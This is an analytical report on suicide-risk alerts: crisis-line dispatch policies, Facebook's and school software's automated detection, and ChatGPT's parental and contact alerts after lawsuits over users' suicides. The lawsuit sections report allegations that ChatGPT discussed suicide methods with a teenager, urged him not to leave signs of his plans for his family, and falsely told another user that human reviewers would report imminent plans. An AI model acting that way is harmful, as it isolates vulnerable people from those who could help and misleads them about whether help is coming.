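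A caller's chance of having help dispatched can also depend on who answers. In a 2007 sample from four American centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% at one centre to 8.5% at another. Differences between the centres' callers may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. In interviews for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, staff of youth helplines had no firm consensus on what "imminent" meant.

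### Callers at imminent risk

Gould and colleagues asked counsellors at eight centres to fill in a form after every call in which they judged someone to be at imminent risk. Between February and September 2012, 132 counsellors reported 491 such calls.

On 76.4% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe. Counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's cooperation on 19.1% of calls and without it on 24.6%. On 39.1%, they judged that the danger had fallen enough during the conversation that no rescue was needed.

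In 99 of the calls, an attempt was already in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 47 of these and persuaded the caller to accept them in 30. In ten others, they thought they had reduced the danger enough without sending anyone. So counsellors could often persuade callers to accept help even during an attempt.

Counsellors intervened without the caller's cooperation on 18% of calls where the caller engaged well with them and 54% of calls where the caller did not. Volunteers did so on 43% of calls, compared with 24% for paid staff. Paid staff may be better at winning callers over, but the researchers did not adjust for differences in the calls each group received. The study also relied on counsellors' own accounts, and nobody followed up with callers to find out who survived.

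### Whether callers think it helped

In a later study, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they had called one of 12 centres. Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. But 40.8% had thought about suicide again since the call.

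Just over half of these callers had attempted suicide before, and 42% said that at the time of the call they had wanted to die more than to live. The counsellors still handled their calls without emergency services. An alarm triggered by a wish to die would have gone off for many people who later said that talking had been enough.

The study can't show whether dispatch works, because counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part. It had no comparison group, and just over a third of the callers whom counsellors invited were interviewed. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened and worked with them reported better results, including fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. A referral to mental health services made no measurable difference to any outcome, which is discouraging if assistants respond mainly with referrals.

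Pew also cites a study that found 4,372 fewer Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide from July 2022 to December 2024 than expected from earlier trends, a difference of 11%. The gap was larger in the ten states where people used 988 most. This is encouraging, but other things changed in those years too, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of talking to a counsellor from the effect of sending an ambulance.

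### Lines with stricter confidentiality

Operators at Trans Lifeline, an American line staffed by trans people, do not call 911 or the police for a caller in danger unless the caller asks them to, as the line explains in *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis*. If the young man refused all help, 988 would have to send someone, while Trans Lifeline would keep talking to him.

Samaritans, which serves the United Kingdom and Ireland, promises confidentiality "in most situations and for most people", with exceptions that include calling an ambulance. It may also pass information to the police or social services, especially if a child or vulnerable adult is at risk. But anonymity partly protects callers, who needn't give a name and whose numbers volunteers cannot see. If callers share no details, Samaritans cannot contact them, except by replying to an email.

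British student helplines appear to work similarly. In a summary of common practice, the Nightline Association's *Suicide calls* reports that helplines rarely break confidentiality when a caller is not at immediate risk, and rarely trace calls.

The evidence on outcomes does not favour one policy over another. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies of telephone lines, including Samaritans and the American lifeline, and all nine found less suicidal distress after calls. But a drop in callers' distress doesn't show how many lives a line saved by sending help without consent, or how many people didn't call because it might do so.

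### What a police visit can cost

In much of the United States, sending help means a police welfare check, in which officers go to a person's address to see whether that person is safe. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement in mental health crises to arrests, injuries and shootings.

In a 2024 statement on why it sometimes involves the police, 988 acknowledges that police encounters can end in injury or death and that Black, Indigenous, LGBTQ and disabled people face discrimination in them. It also lists trauma, shame, and bills for the ambulance and hospital. The person may lose days of work, and money problems may have contributed to the crisis. A police visit can also reveal a young person's sexuality to parents who didn't know, or make things worse for someone living with a violent partner. An involuntary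 hospital stay after the visit can cause further harm.

No one knows how often these things happen to 988 callers. Pew notes that centres lack data on what happens after a call, and Drapeau does not break figures down by race or gender identity. Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) puts trans people at 7.7% to 11% of those who seek crisis help, so any added danger to them would affect a sizeable group. In the 2025 interviews, only five of the 437 callers described themselves as transgender. Some trans callers may have answered "male" or "female", and other trans people may avoid 988 or prefer to text.

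Critics also dispute what counts as consent. *The Problem With 988* (Trans Lifeline, 2024) counts a dispatch as non-consensual if the caller was coerced into agreeing. 988 also excludes coerced agreement from its definition of a voluntary dispatch, but the centres decide how to record each case. If a caller says yes because they expect the police to come anyway, the dispatch could easily be recorded as voluntary.

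Critics also complain of secrecy. Rob Wipond, writing for Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, reported in 2020 that centres in the network traced tens of thousands of calls while advertising a confidential service. 988's policy doesn't require counsellors to tell callers who have refused help that someone is on the way. Vibrant dropped the phrase "active rescue" when it revised its rules in 2022. But Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that in practice the new policy was "not that different".

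Some criticism of dispatch without consent overstates how common it is. It happens on one in 120 calls to 988, so Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* is wrong, at least about that line, to call it "a very common occurrence" on American suicide hotlines.

Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital and 23% that they might end up in jail. These fears look exaggerated for the average caller, but less so for someone who intends to die that night. Centres reported sending help without consent about once for every four calls from people at imminent risk, so the callers in most danger have the strongest reason to hide it.

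### Why 988 still sends help

The best argument for dispatching emergency services comes from calls in which counsellors didn't. In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues listened in on 33 calls in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in only six. In eight others the caller changed their mind, and in the remaining 19 the researchers saw no sign that the danger had fallen. The network wrote its policy on imminent risk in response to findings like these. Someone already injured may need medical treatment within minutes, which nobody can give over the phone.

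988 also argues that a refusal may not be a settled decision. Most suicidal people are ambivalent about dying until the end, and acute distress can narrow a person's thinking until they see no other way out. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs can impair their judgement further. 988 believes that somebody who rings a suicide prevention line has shown that part of them wants to live.

The argument that people who contact a crisis line are asking to be rescued is weaker for an AI assistant. A person who calls 988 has chosen a service whose stated purpose is to prevent suicide. Someone who opens ChatGPT to write a cover letter and ends up typing that they want to die has not made that choice, though their life may be in just as much danger.

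### Mobile crisis teams in place of police

The usual compromise is to send a mobile crisis team. It usually has at least two trained staff, one of them a licensed or credentialed clinician, who try to settle the crisis where the person is. Under 988's policy, centres must find out what local alternatives exist before they ask 911 to send anyone.

American states and territories had about 2,000 of these teams in 2024, according to NRI, and the teams saw 890,753 people. Crisis lines sent them after an average of 4.9% of contacts, more than three times as often as they sent the police. On average, the teams resolved 64% of cases at the first visit and took 15% to an emergency room. The police became involved or made an arrest in 4.8% of cases.

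These figures suggest that a visit need not involve the police, but they don't show that mobile teams get better results with the same people, since dispatchers may reserve the most dangerous cases for police and ambulances. Police involvement also varied by state, from none in some to 29% in another. And 988 counts "co-responder" teams, which pair mental health workers with police officers, as mobile crisis response, so a caller who agrees to a crisis team might still be visited by an officer.

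### What a counsellor can find out

A counsellor on a live call can ask follow-up questions and hear how the person answers. They may learn more from slurred speech, a long silence or someone else's voice in the room than from the words. An assistant can also ask follow-up questions, but in a typed conversation it sees only the written answers, and a company employee who reviews the conversation later can't ask any questions.

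Even on live calls, counsellors often don't learn important facts about the caller. In 19% of the 2012 calls, they didn't know whether the caller was intoxicated. In 21%, they didn't know whether the caller had reasons for living, and in more than 30%, they didn't know whether the caller had attempted suicide before. From one group, about a tenth of callers, they usually learned that the person intended to die and had a plan, but almost nothing else. These callers were the least willing to talk, and the researchers judged them to be at the highest risk.

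Psychiatric nurses interviewed for *Creating a Safety Net*, a 2026 study, found it harder to assess suicide risk by telephone than in person. They had sometimes sent patients to an emergency department when they might not have done so face to face. Reviewers who have only a transcript would probably be even more cautious and raise more false alarms.

A counsellor can also reduce the danger while assessing it. In nearly two in five of the 2012 calls, the danger fell enough during the call that no rescue was needed. A reviewer who reads a conversation an hour later is judging how the person was an hour earlier. The counsellor can also stay on the line until help arrives, and can ring the hospital or the person afterwards. Sending help requires knowing where the person is, and an AI company may have little more than an email address and a rough location.

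An assistant might do better than a crisis line with people who come back. In *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, staff describe "familiar callers", who ring regularly for company and often aren't in an acute crisis. A counsellor who recognises the caller's voice can allow for that, but the next call may go to a colleague who doesn't. An assistant that kept a record of past conversations would have that context every time.

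Alerting a relative brings in someone who knows the person, but 988's records suggest it may also make the police more likely to come without consent. Between April and September 2021, centres recorded 4,150 dispatches with consent and 4,043 without it when people at imminent risk called for themselves. When somebody else, such as a relative or friend, called about them, the figures were 744 and 1,316. In these cases, 988 advises counsellors to try a three-way call with the person at risk and to check that the relative is willing and able to help. A relative alerted by an AI company may have no counsellor to take these steps, and may simply call 911.

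## Automated alarms on Facebook and in schools

Facebook and several companies that sell software to American schools look for signs that someone is suicidal, whereas a crisis line finds out when the person gets in touch. The companies' programs scan what people write to friends, to teachers or for themselves, and whoever reads a flagged passage may tell the school or the police. An AI company that raised alarms about its users would be doing much the same thing.

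### How a Facebook post leads to a police visit

Facebook users had long been able to report a friend's post if they thought the friend might be suicidal. In 2017 the company began searching for such posts and live videos itself, as Rosen announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017). Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, described the steps:

1. A classifier scores the post and the comments under it by how closely they resemble earlier posts that reviewers confirmed as suicidal.
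2. A second program combines those scores with other facts, such as the hour and the day of the week. Experts had told Facebook that suicidal thoughts are common in the early morning and on Sundays.
3. If the result is high enough, a trained employee reads the post and decides whether the person is at risk.
4. If so, Facebook shows the person helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend.
5. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may ask the local authorities to check on the person.

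The last three steps are the same when a friend reports the post.

The first version flagged too many harmless posts, such as ones that said "I want to kill myself" in a complaint about having so much homework. The engineers improved it by training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless.

Comments from friends were an important clue. Under the most serious posts, people wrote things like "Tell me where you are", while "I'm here for you" was more typical of less urgent ones. So the program relied partly on people who knew the user and were already worried, whereas an assistant has no such comments to use.

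### Ten checks a day

Rosen reported more than 100 welfare checks in the month before the announcement. By November 2018, the total for the past year was 3,500, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). That figure excludes checks that began with another user's report.

Ten checks a day is very few for a company with more than two billion users. That is fewer than two a year per million users, while about 105 people per million worldwide die by suicide each year. If Facebook's users died by suicide at that rate, the system would have prevented fewer than 2% of their suicides even if every check had prevented a death. Facebook must have set its threshold for calling the police very high, or missed most people in danger, or both.

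The number has grown since. Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, reported sending emergency services more than 19,000 alerts in 2025 about posts on Facebook and Instagram. This total appears to include alerts about posts that users reported, so it can't show how much alerts from automated detection have grown.

### Why Europe was left out

Facebook did not offer the system in the European Union. VICE News blamed European privacy law, but the company would not confirm this and called the matter "a sensitive issue". Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US* points to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which websites need consent to collect personal data, including mental health data. The GDPR is probably the main reason. It took effect only in May 2018, but Facebook would have known in 2017 that it was coming.

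In November 2020, Instagram (2020) announced a partial version for both platforms in the EU. The software could make suicidal posts harder to find and delete those that clearly broke the rules. It could not send them to a human reviewer, so a flag never led to an offer of help or a call to the emergency services. A suicidal person could therefore lose a post that a friend might have answered, and the platform would not offer help in its place.

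Instagram said at the time that it was discussing the rest of the system with regulators. Meta's current description, *Suicide prevention*, refers to "many countries" where the company can use the technology to get people help, but does not list them.

### Marks, Barnett and Torous

The law professor Mason Marks made the most detailed case against Facebook's system in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), which compares it with the algorithms that hospitals develop from medical records. Hospital researchers need approval from an ethics board, must by law protect patients' privacy, and publish their methods. Facebook did not have to do any of this, although its predictions could lead police to enter someone's home without a warrant.

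Marks also argued that Facebook had trained its program on the wrong data. Researchers with medical records can find out which patients later attempted suicide. Facebook had only its users' reports and its reviewers' decisions about them, so the program may have learned to predict what worries reviewers rather than who will attempt suicide. This is a serious objection, and better software would not fix the problem without data on actual suicide attempts.

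Marks worried most about what happens when police arrive. After a warning from Facebook, police in Ohio visited a woman who told them she was not suicidal. The officers said they would take her to hospital against her will if she refused to go. Facebook also used the system in countries where attempting suicide was then a crime, including Singapore and Malaysia, which have since changed their laws. Marks wanted users to be able to opt out, independent experts to monitor safety, and companies to prefer gentle responses, such as referral to counselling, over police visits.

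Barnett and Torous were more sympathetic in *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation* (2019). CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* reports that they praised the effort as "innovative" but wanted Facebook to follow the standards of clinical research, with outside review and informed consent. Torous, a psychiatrist, doubted that the average user knew about the screening. Facebook replied that its technology did not measure a person's overall suicide risk or collect health data.

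The critics disagreed about how much user data Facebook should keep. Facebook scored each post separately and said it deleted low scores within 30 days. Barnett and Torous proposed a separate model for each user, trained on that person's past posts. Marks objected in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that Facebook would then keep a permanent mental health profile of everyone and still miss people who attempt suicide without any history.

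Marks is right about people without a history. But an AI company would have to keep a record of the woman's earlier Sunday messages to avoid raising an alert about her every week, and that record would carry the privacy risks Marks describes.

Facebook also had defenders. In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, Toomey called the argument that the system should be regulated like medicine "misguided and alarmist". John Draper, who directed the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, praised the company for being ahead of others, though Advisory Board (2019) notes that the Lifeline had received funding from Facebook.

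### What police do with an alert

Some of the best reporting on what happens after an alert comes from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, where police have worked with Meta since 2022. According to *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* (Srivastava, 2026), Meta emails a police office in Lucknow, usually with a phone number linked to the account. Officers trace the phone and send the details to the local police, who try to arrive within 15 minutes.

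One night in November 2025, an alert led police to a 22-year-old man who had already harmed himself. His parents were at home and did not know anything was wrong. The officer, who had no set procedure for counselling the man, asked him why he wanted to die, warned him gently about the legal consequences, and told his parents not to scold him. The man survived.

A month earlier, police had reached the village of a 19-year-old within 16 minutes of an alert, but his phone was registered in someone else's name, so they showed his video to villagers until somebody recognised him. They found him about to make an attempt. In another case, officers went door to door with a college student's photograph. When they found her, she denied being suicidal and said she had posted the video to get views. By then, many of her neighbours must have known that the police thought she was suicidal.

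The state's police claim large numbers of rescues. Greater Kashmir reported nearly 740 alerts and 457 lives saved between January 2023 and mid-June 2024. The number of lives saved had reached 1,597 by November 2025, according to Srivastava, and 3,011 by the end of May 2026, according to The Tribune's *UP cops prevent suicide in 8 minutes after Meta alert* (2026). On these figures, the police saved about 46 people a month until November 2025 and about 236 a month after that. Either Meta began sending far more alerts or the police changed how they count.

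Some of these people would almost certainly have died without the alert. Nobody can say how many, because most suicide attempts are not fatal and some of the people may not have been about to make one. The officer who runs the Lucknow office wondered what would happen if someone tried again a month later. The police were in talks with UNICEF to provide counselling by telephone.

### From posts to conversations

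Meta has since begun applying the same approach to its AI assistant. In February 2026, Instagram announced that it would tell parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide. PBS quoted the company's concern that too many notifications "could make the notifications less useful overall".

In July, Meta extended the alerts to teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. Employees review every flagged conversation before an alert goes out, but the company alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta accepts that some of these alerts will be needless. It is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that a user of any age is at imminent risk.

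A conversation with an assistant is more private than a Facebook post. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) argue that it should have more protection, since nobody writes it for other people to read. They examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies, focusing mainly on threats to others. No company disclosed what specific facts would lead it to report a user to the authorities, or whether it would tell the user afterwards.

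### Software on school computers

American schools buy monitoring software from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian, Bark and Securly. It runs in the background on school devices and accounts, and looks for signs of self-harm in what students type or search for. Many products also look for violence, bullying or drug use. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their school monitored students online. Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) write in *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* that many parents don't know about the monitoring.

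The software usually alerts school staff first, not parents. GoGuardian Beacon, which is designed to detect suicide risk, sorts its alerts by urgency and sends them to staff the school has chosen. The Independent reports that Gaggle's alerts often go to the phones of a school's emergency contacts at night. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* adds that districts often ask the local police to check on students after hours. After an alert at night, a student may therefore see a police officer before a counsellor.

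Gaggle reported more than 235,000 alerts about self-harm and violence in the 2020–21 school year, according to District Administration. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a single year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, which carries a press investigation of the district, reports that the share was about one in four at one school for the arts. Students who write stories and poems on school accounts may give the software more text to flag.

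In 2025 the Associated Press analysed more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had flagged over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials had dismissed almost two thirds of them as non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. The Associated Press also reported that nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, had led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. That is a high rate for an intervention that can itself do harm, although some of those students may have been in great danger.

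School staff also describe students whom the software helped. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024, first published in 2023), a RAND Corporation report, draws on interviews with school staff and health care providers. K-12 Dive reports that some of them knew of students at imminent risk whom the school would not otherwise have found. A counsellor in Vancouver valued even the less serious alerts, because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know.

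Those benefits depend on having a counsellor. Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told Newsday that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools without enough mental health staff. EFF, a digital rights group, reads the RAND report as showing that such schools often pass alerts to the police. RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or harms, so EFF goes too far when it also takes the report to show that monitoring may do more harm than good.

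Alerts can also expose what students wrote. Gaggle sends staff a link to a screenshot, and anyone with the link could open it without logging in. After the Vancouver district accidentally released such records to reporters, Gaggle began requiring a login after 72 hours, leaving the link open until then so that emergency contacts could respond quickly. A student who learns that outsiders could read a diary entry may well stop writing on the school's laptop, and the software will then raise no alert even if the student is at risk.

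Some schools use Alongside, a wellness chatbot that checks with the student before it alerts anyone. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, when a message suggests that a student is at risk of serious harm, the chatbot asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes, it automatically alerts school staff while it asks more questions, such as those on the Columbia scale, gives a crisis line number and helps with a safety plan. If the student says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours. This should prevent many false alarms, such as those set off by complaints about homework. But a student who wants to hide the danger can keep adults from finding out for up to a day by saying no.

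### How quickly suicidal thoughts change

Suicidal thoughts can change a lot within hours. Psychologists have measured these changes by sending people short questionnaires on their phones several times a day. Kleiman and colleagues published two such studies in 2017, one of 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and one of 36 psychiatric inpatients. In both, more than a quarter of ratings differed from the one a few hours earlier by at least one standard deviation, a substantial change. Nearly all participants had at least one change of this size. Hopelessness and loneliness also varied, but they were poor predictors of the next change in suicidal thoughts.

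Coppersmith and colleagues (2023) followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, questioning them every ten minutes during some hours. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent to act passed faster than the desire to die. A person's level of intent predicted their later intent for only two or three hours, while their desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours.

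From the ordinary questionnaires alone, which were further apart, the researchers would have estimated that periods of severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours on average. With questions every ten minutes, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours.

Police who arrive within 15 minutes of an alert can therefore reach someone while the intent is still there. A school counsellor who asks on Monday about something a student wrote on Saturday will often hear that the student is fine, which may be true. But Saturday's alert may still have been right, and the student could be in danger again next weekend. A parent or friend who gets an alert from an AI company a few hours late may also find that the crisis has passed. They can still help, but mostly by preparing for the next one.

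### When researchers pick up the phone

Researchers who collect these answers have to decide what to do about the alarming ones. Nock and colleagues (2021) put the question to 24 experts, including scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. They agreed on many points, such as what to tell participants at the start, how staff should review incoming answers and how to respond to different levels of risk. They thought other points needed more evidence.

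In these studies, a high rating of intent to act usually triggers a call. Suicidal thoughts alone usually don't, because nearly everyone taking part has them. A less alarming answer may trigger an automatic message with crisis line numbers. Staff generally call the participant first and assess the danger by talking. They turn to a named contact or the emergency services if they can't reach the person or can't agree on a way to stay safe.

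Studies differ more in how fast staff respond. In some, an alarming answer alerts a clinician immediately. In others, staff check the answers once a day, and participants know from the start that nobody checks them at night.

Participants have agreed to this in advance, and the researchers have their phone numbers. A participant who doesn't want a call can choose a lower number on the scale, so even this system depends on trust. But the researchers contact the participant first about an alarming answer, whereas under Facebook's procedure police can arrive at a user's door before anyone has spoken to the user.

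### What the operators know about outcomes

Facebook can say how often it has called the emergency services, but not whether this helped. A spokeswoman told Marks that the company usually does not learn the outcome of a check because first responders keep it confidential. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2022 review, concluded that researchers still needed large studies to test whether such algorithms reduce suicides. Meta has not published error rates by country or language for the alerts it sends to police.

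Schools know more about what happens to their students, but they have published little of it. Paige and colleagues wrote in TIME that nobody had studied how many at-risk students the software misses. They added that nobody had documented how schools and police respond to alerts, whether flagged students get care, or whether any have violent encounters with the police.

GoGuardian (2025) estimates that Beacon has prevented 18,623 students from coming to physical harm since March 2020. The estimate depends on guessing what those students would have done without an alert. The company also points to Neosho, a Missouri district that averaged two suicides a year before using the software and had none in four years with it.

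Neosho's four years without a suicide are less impressive than they sound. GoGuardian describes the district's earlier suicide rate as 30 times the national average. If that refers to the same two deaths a year, a district of Neosho's size would normally have about one suicide every 15 years. If the district had returned to the national average for whatever reason, it would probably have had no suicides in those four years.

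*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, is a more serious attempt. It compares changes in youth suicide rates between 2018 and 2022 in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 counties without it. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, according to GoGuardian, the rate was 26% lower in the Beacon counties.

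The comparison over time is better evidence than a count of rescues because it accounts for lasting differences between the counties. But it can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. For example, districts that bought Beacon during the pandemic may also have hired counsellors. An effect of 26% would also be remarkably large for software that monitors only school devices and accounts, given that direct follow-up contact with patients reduced attempts by about 17%.

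A state could get a better answer by introducing the software in randomly chosen districts a year or two before the others. Suicides would probably still be too rare for a useful comparison, but the state could compare hospital visits for self-harm. It could also ask the flagged students, some months later, whether they were glad that somebody had been told.

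## ChatGPT: from crisis-line referrals to alerts for parents and chosen contacts

Facebook had been raising alarms about suicidal users for years when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI began alerting some parents only in September 2025, and in May 2026 it added alerts to contacts that adult users choose. Both features followed two deaths in early 2025 that became widely known, one through a mother's writing and the other through a lawsuit.

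### Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine

Sophie Rottenberg, 29, had left her job as a public health policy analyst in Washington and spent the summer of 2024 travelling. That autumn she told her parents she was anxious and sleeping badly, which they attributed to her job search. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry.

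Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg had not told her parents, her best friend or her human therapist how bad things were. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be so, but a transcript can't show whom she would have told without one. Reiley and her husband decided not to sue, but Reiley, a journalist, has told the family's story publicly and is pressing the AI industry to change.

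Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the case the first of its kind against the company. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discussed methods with him and drew him away from his family. The complaint also says that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to.

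The complaint also objects to an exchange from late 2024, in which Adam wrote that when his anxiety was bad, it was calming to know that he could end his life. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining such an escape. Joel Paris says much the same about chronically suicidal patients, but he was writing for therapists, who can understand why a patient finds the thought comforting and still treat the unhappiness behind it. A teenager who hears from a chatbot only that the comfort is understandable may take it as approval.

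Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that, by the family's count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages. An alert for every mention would have reached his parents about once a day over the seven months he used ChatGPT. Parents might stop reading alerts that came so often. But according to the complaint, Adam's parents were unaware of the danger until it was too late, and the first alert would have come months before he died. A rule that notified them once, and again only if he seemed to be getting worse, could have given the same early warning with far fewer alerts.

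### What the lawsuits ask for

In their amended complaint, dated 22 October 2025, the Raines ask the court to make OpenAI notify parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal ideation. That includes passive ideation, so parents would hear about a wish to be dead even if their child had no thought of acting on it. The Raines also want age verification, parental consent for minors, refusals that users cannot get around, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

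The family also demands that ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when someone discusses self-harm or suicide methods. The complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation" on these subjects, and that this kept Adam talking to a product instead of to people. Saltz and Leibowicz argue, however, that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself do harm. If ChatGPT both ended the conversation and alerted a parent, as the family demands, a teenager might have nobody to talk to until the parent read the alert.

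On 6 November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven more suits against OpenAI. According to a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), four concern people who died by suicide, aged 17, 23, 26 and 48. The other three concern people who survived, including Jacob Irwin, who needed inpatient care for mania and psychosis. In *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2025), he asks for mandatory reporting to emergency contacts when users express suicidal ideation or delusional beliefs. Courthouse News reports a similar demand about suicidal ideation in a later suit over the death of Austin Gray.

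These two demands go further than the Raines' because they would cover adults. An emergency contact is presumably someone the user has named, but neither demand specifies whether every user would have to name one, or whether an adult could object to a particular alert.

Some of the cases support alerts better than others. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the family of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025, had no idea how badly she was suffering. An alert would have told them something new. An alert to the wife or friend of Joe Ceccanti, 48, would have added little. His wife already knew that he was in trouble and had begged him to stop using ChatGPT, his friend had stepped in, and a behavioural health centre had evaluated him and released him within hours.

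Joshua Enneking, 26, seems to have wanted his conversations with ChatGPT to raise an alarm. His family's lawyers say he asked it when a human reviewer would report a conversation, and it answered that this was rare and usually required imminent, specific plans. On 3 August 2025 he described such plans and waited for hours, but nobody came. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that no system of human review existed. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, which suggests that ChatGPT's answer about reporting was wrong.

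The usual objections to alarms hardly apply to someone who asks for one. In Skåne, patients with access to brief admission could get a hospital bed by requesting it, and an assistant could similarly offer to bring in a counsellor whenever a user asked. If the assistant can't send help, it should say so, because a person who believes help is coming may not call anyone else.

### OpenAI's answer in court

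OpenAI replied to the Raines on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI added that he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years and felt people had ignored his cries for help. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued that any harm came partly from his "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbade asking for advice about self-harm.

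The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the first complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

Both sides can cite the hundred referrals. ChatGPT repeatedly pointed Adam toward other people, but the hundredth referral adds little if the first 99 have changed nothing, and a person in ChatGPT's place would have tried something else at some point.

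Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter to OpenAI's argument about causation, which a court will have to settle. For alerts, a long history would make his case more like that of the woman with the Sunday messages than that of the young man in his first crisis. A single statement would be less informative, but his baseline risk would be higher and there would be more reason to watch for a change. Relatives and friends can easily miss a teenager's cries for help when they come as hints, and a notice stating that suicide had come up would be harder to misread.

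A California court has since coordinated the Raine case and similar ones into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the plaintiffs' lawyers said at the time that they would file more cases.

### Police, parents and a promise about teenagers

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it was not currently referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is helping people* gives users' privacy as the reason. That left crisis-line referral as the main response to a suicidal user of any age.

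The following month, Altman announced different rules for teenagers. If a user under 18 had suicidal ideation, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. The company was also building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and would treat users as under 18 if their age was in doubt. Altman acknowledged that teenagers' safety, privacy and freedom were in conflict.

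OpenAI introduced the alerts to parents that same month, as part of ChatGPT's parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, OpenAI notifies the parent when its system detects that the teenager is in "acute distress". Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT* says experts would help to guide this feature. The trigger seems narrower than the one in the Raines' complaint. A 16-year-old who writes calmly every week that he wishes he were dead has expressed suicidal ideation, but he might not appear to be in acute distress.

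It is less clear what has become of OpenAI's promise to call the authorities. In November 2025, ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* still described the details as unclear. Cheon and colleagues collected the companies' policies in October 2026 and found an April 2026 OpenAI safety notice that describes referring users to the police over imminent and credible risks to other people, but not over self-harm. However, OpenAI's privacy policy, updated later, still lets the company share information with governments for the safety of users.

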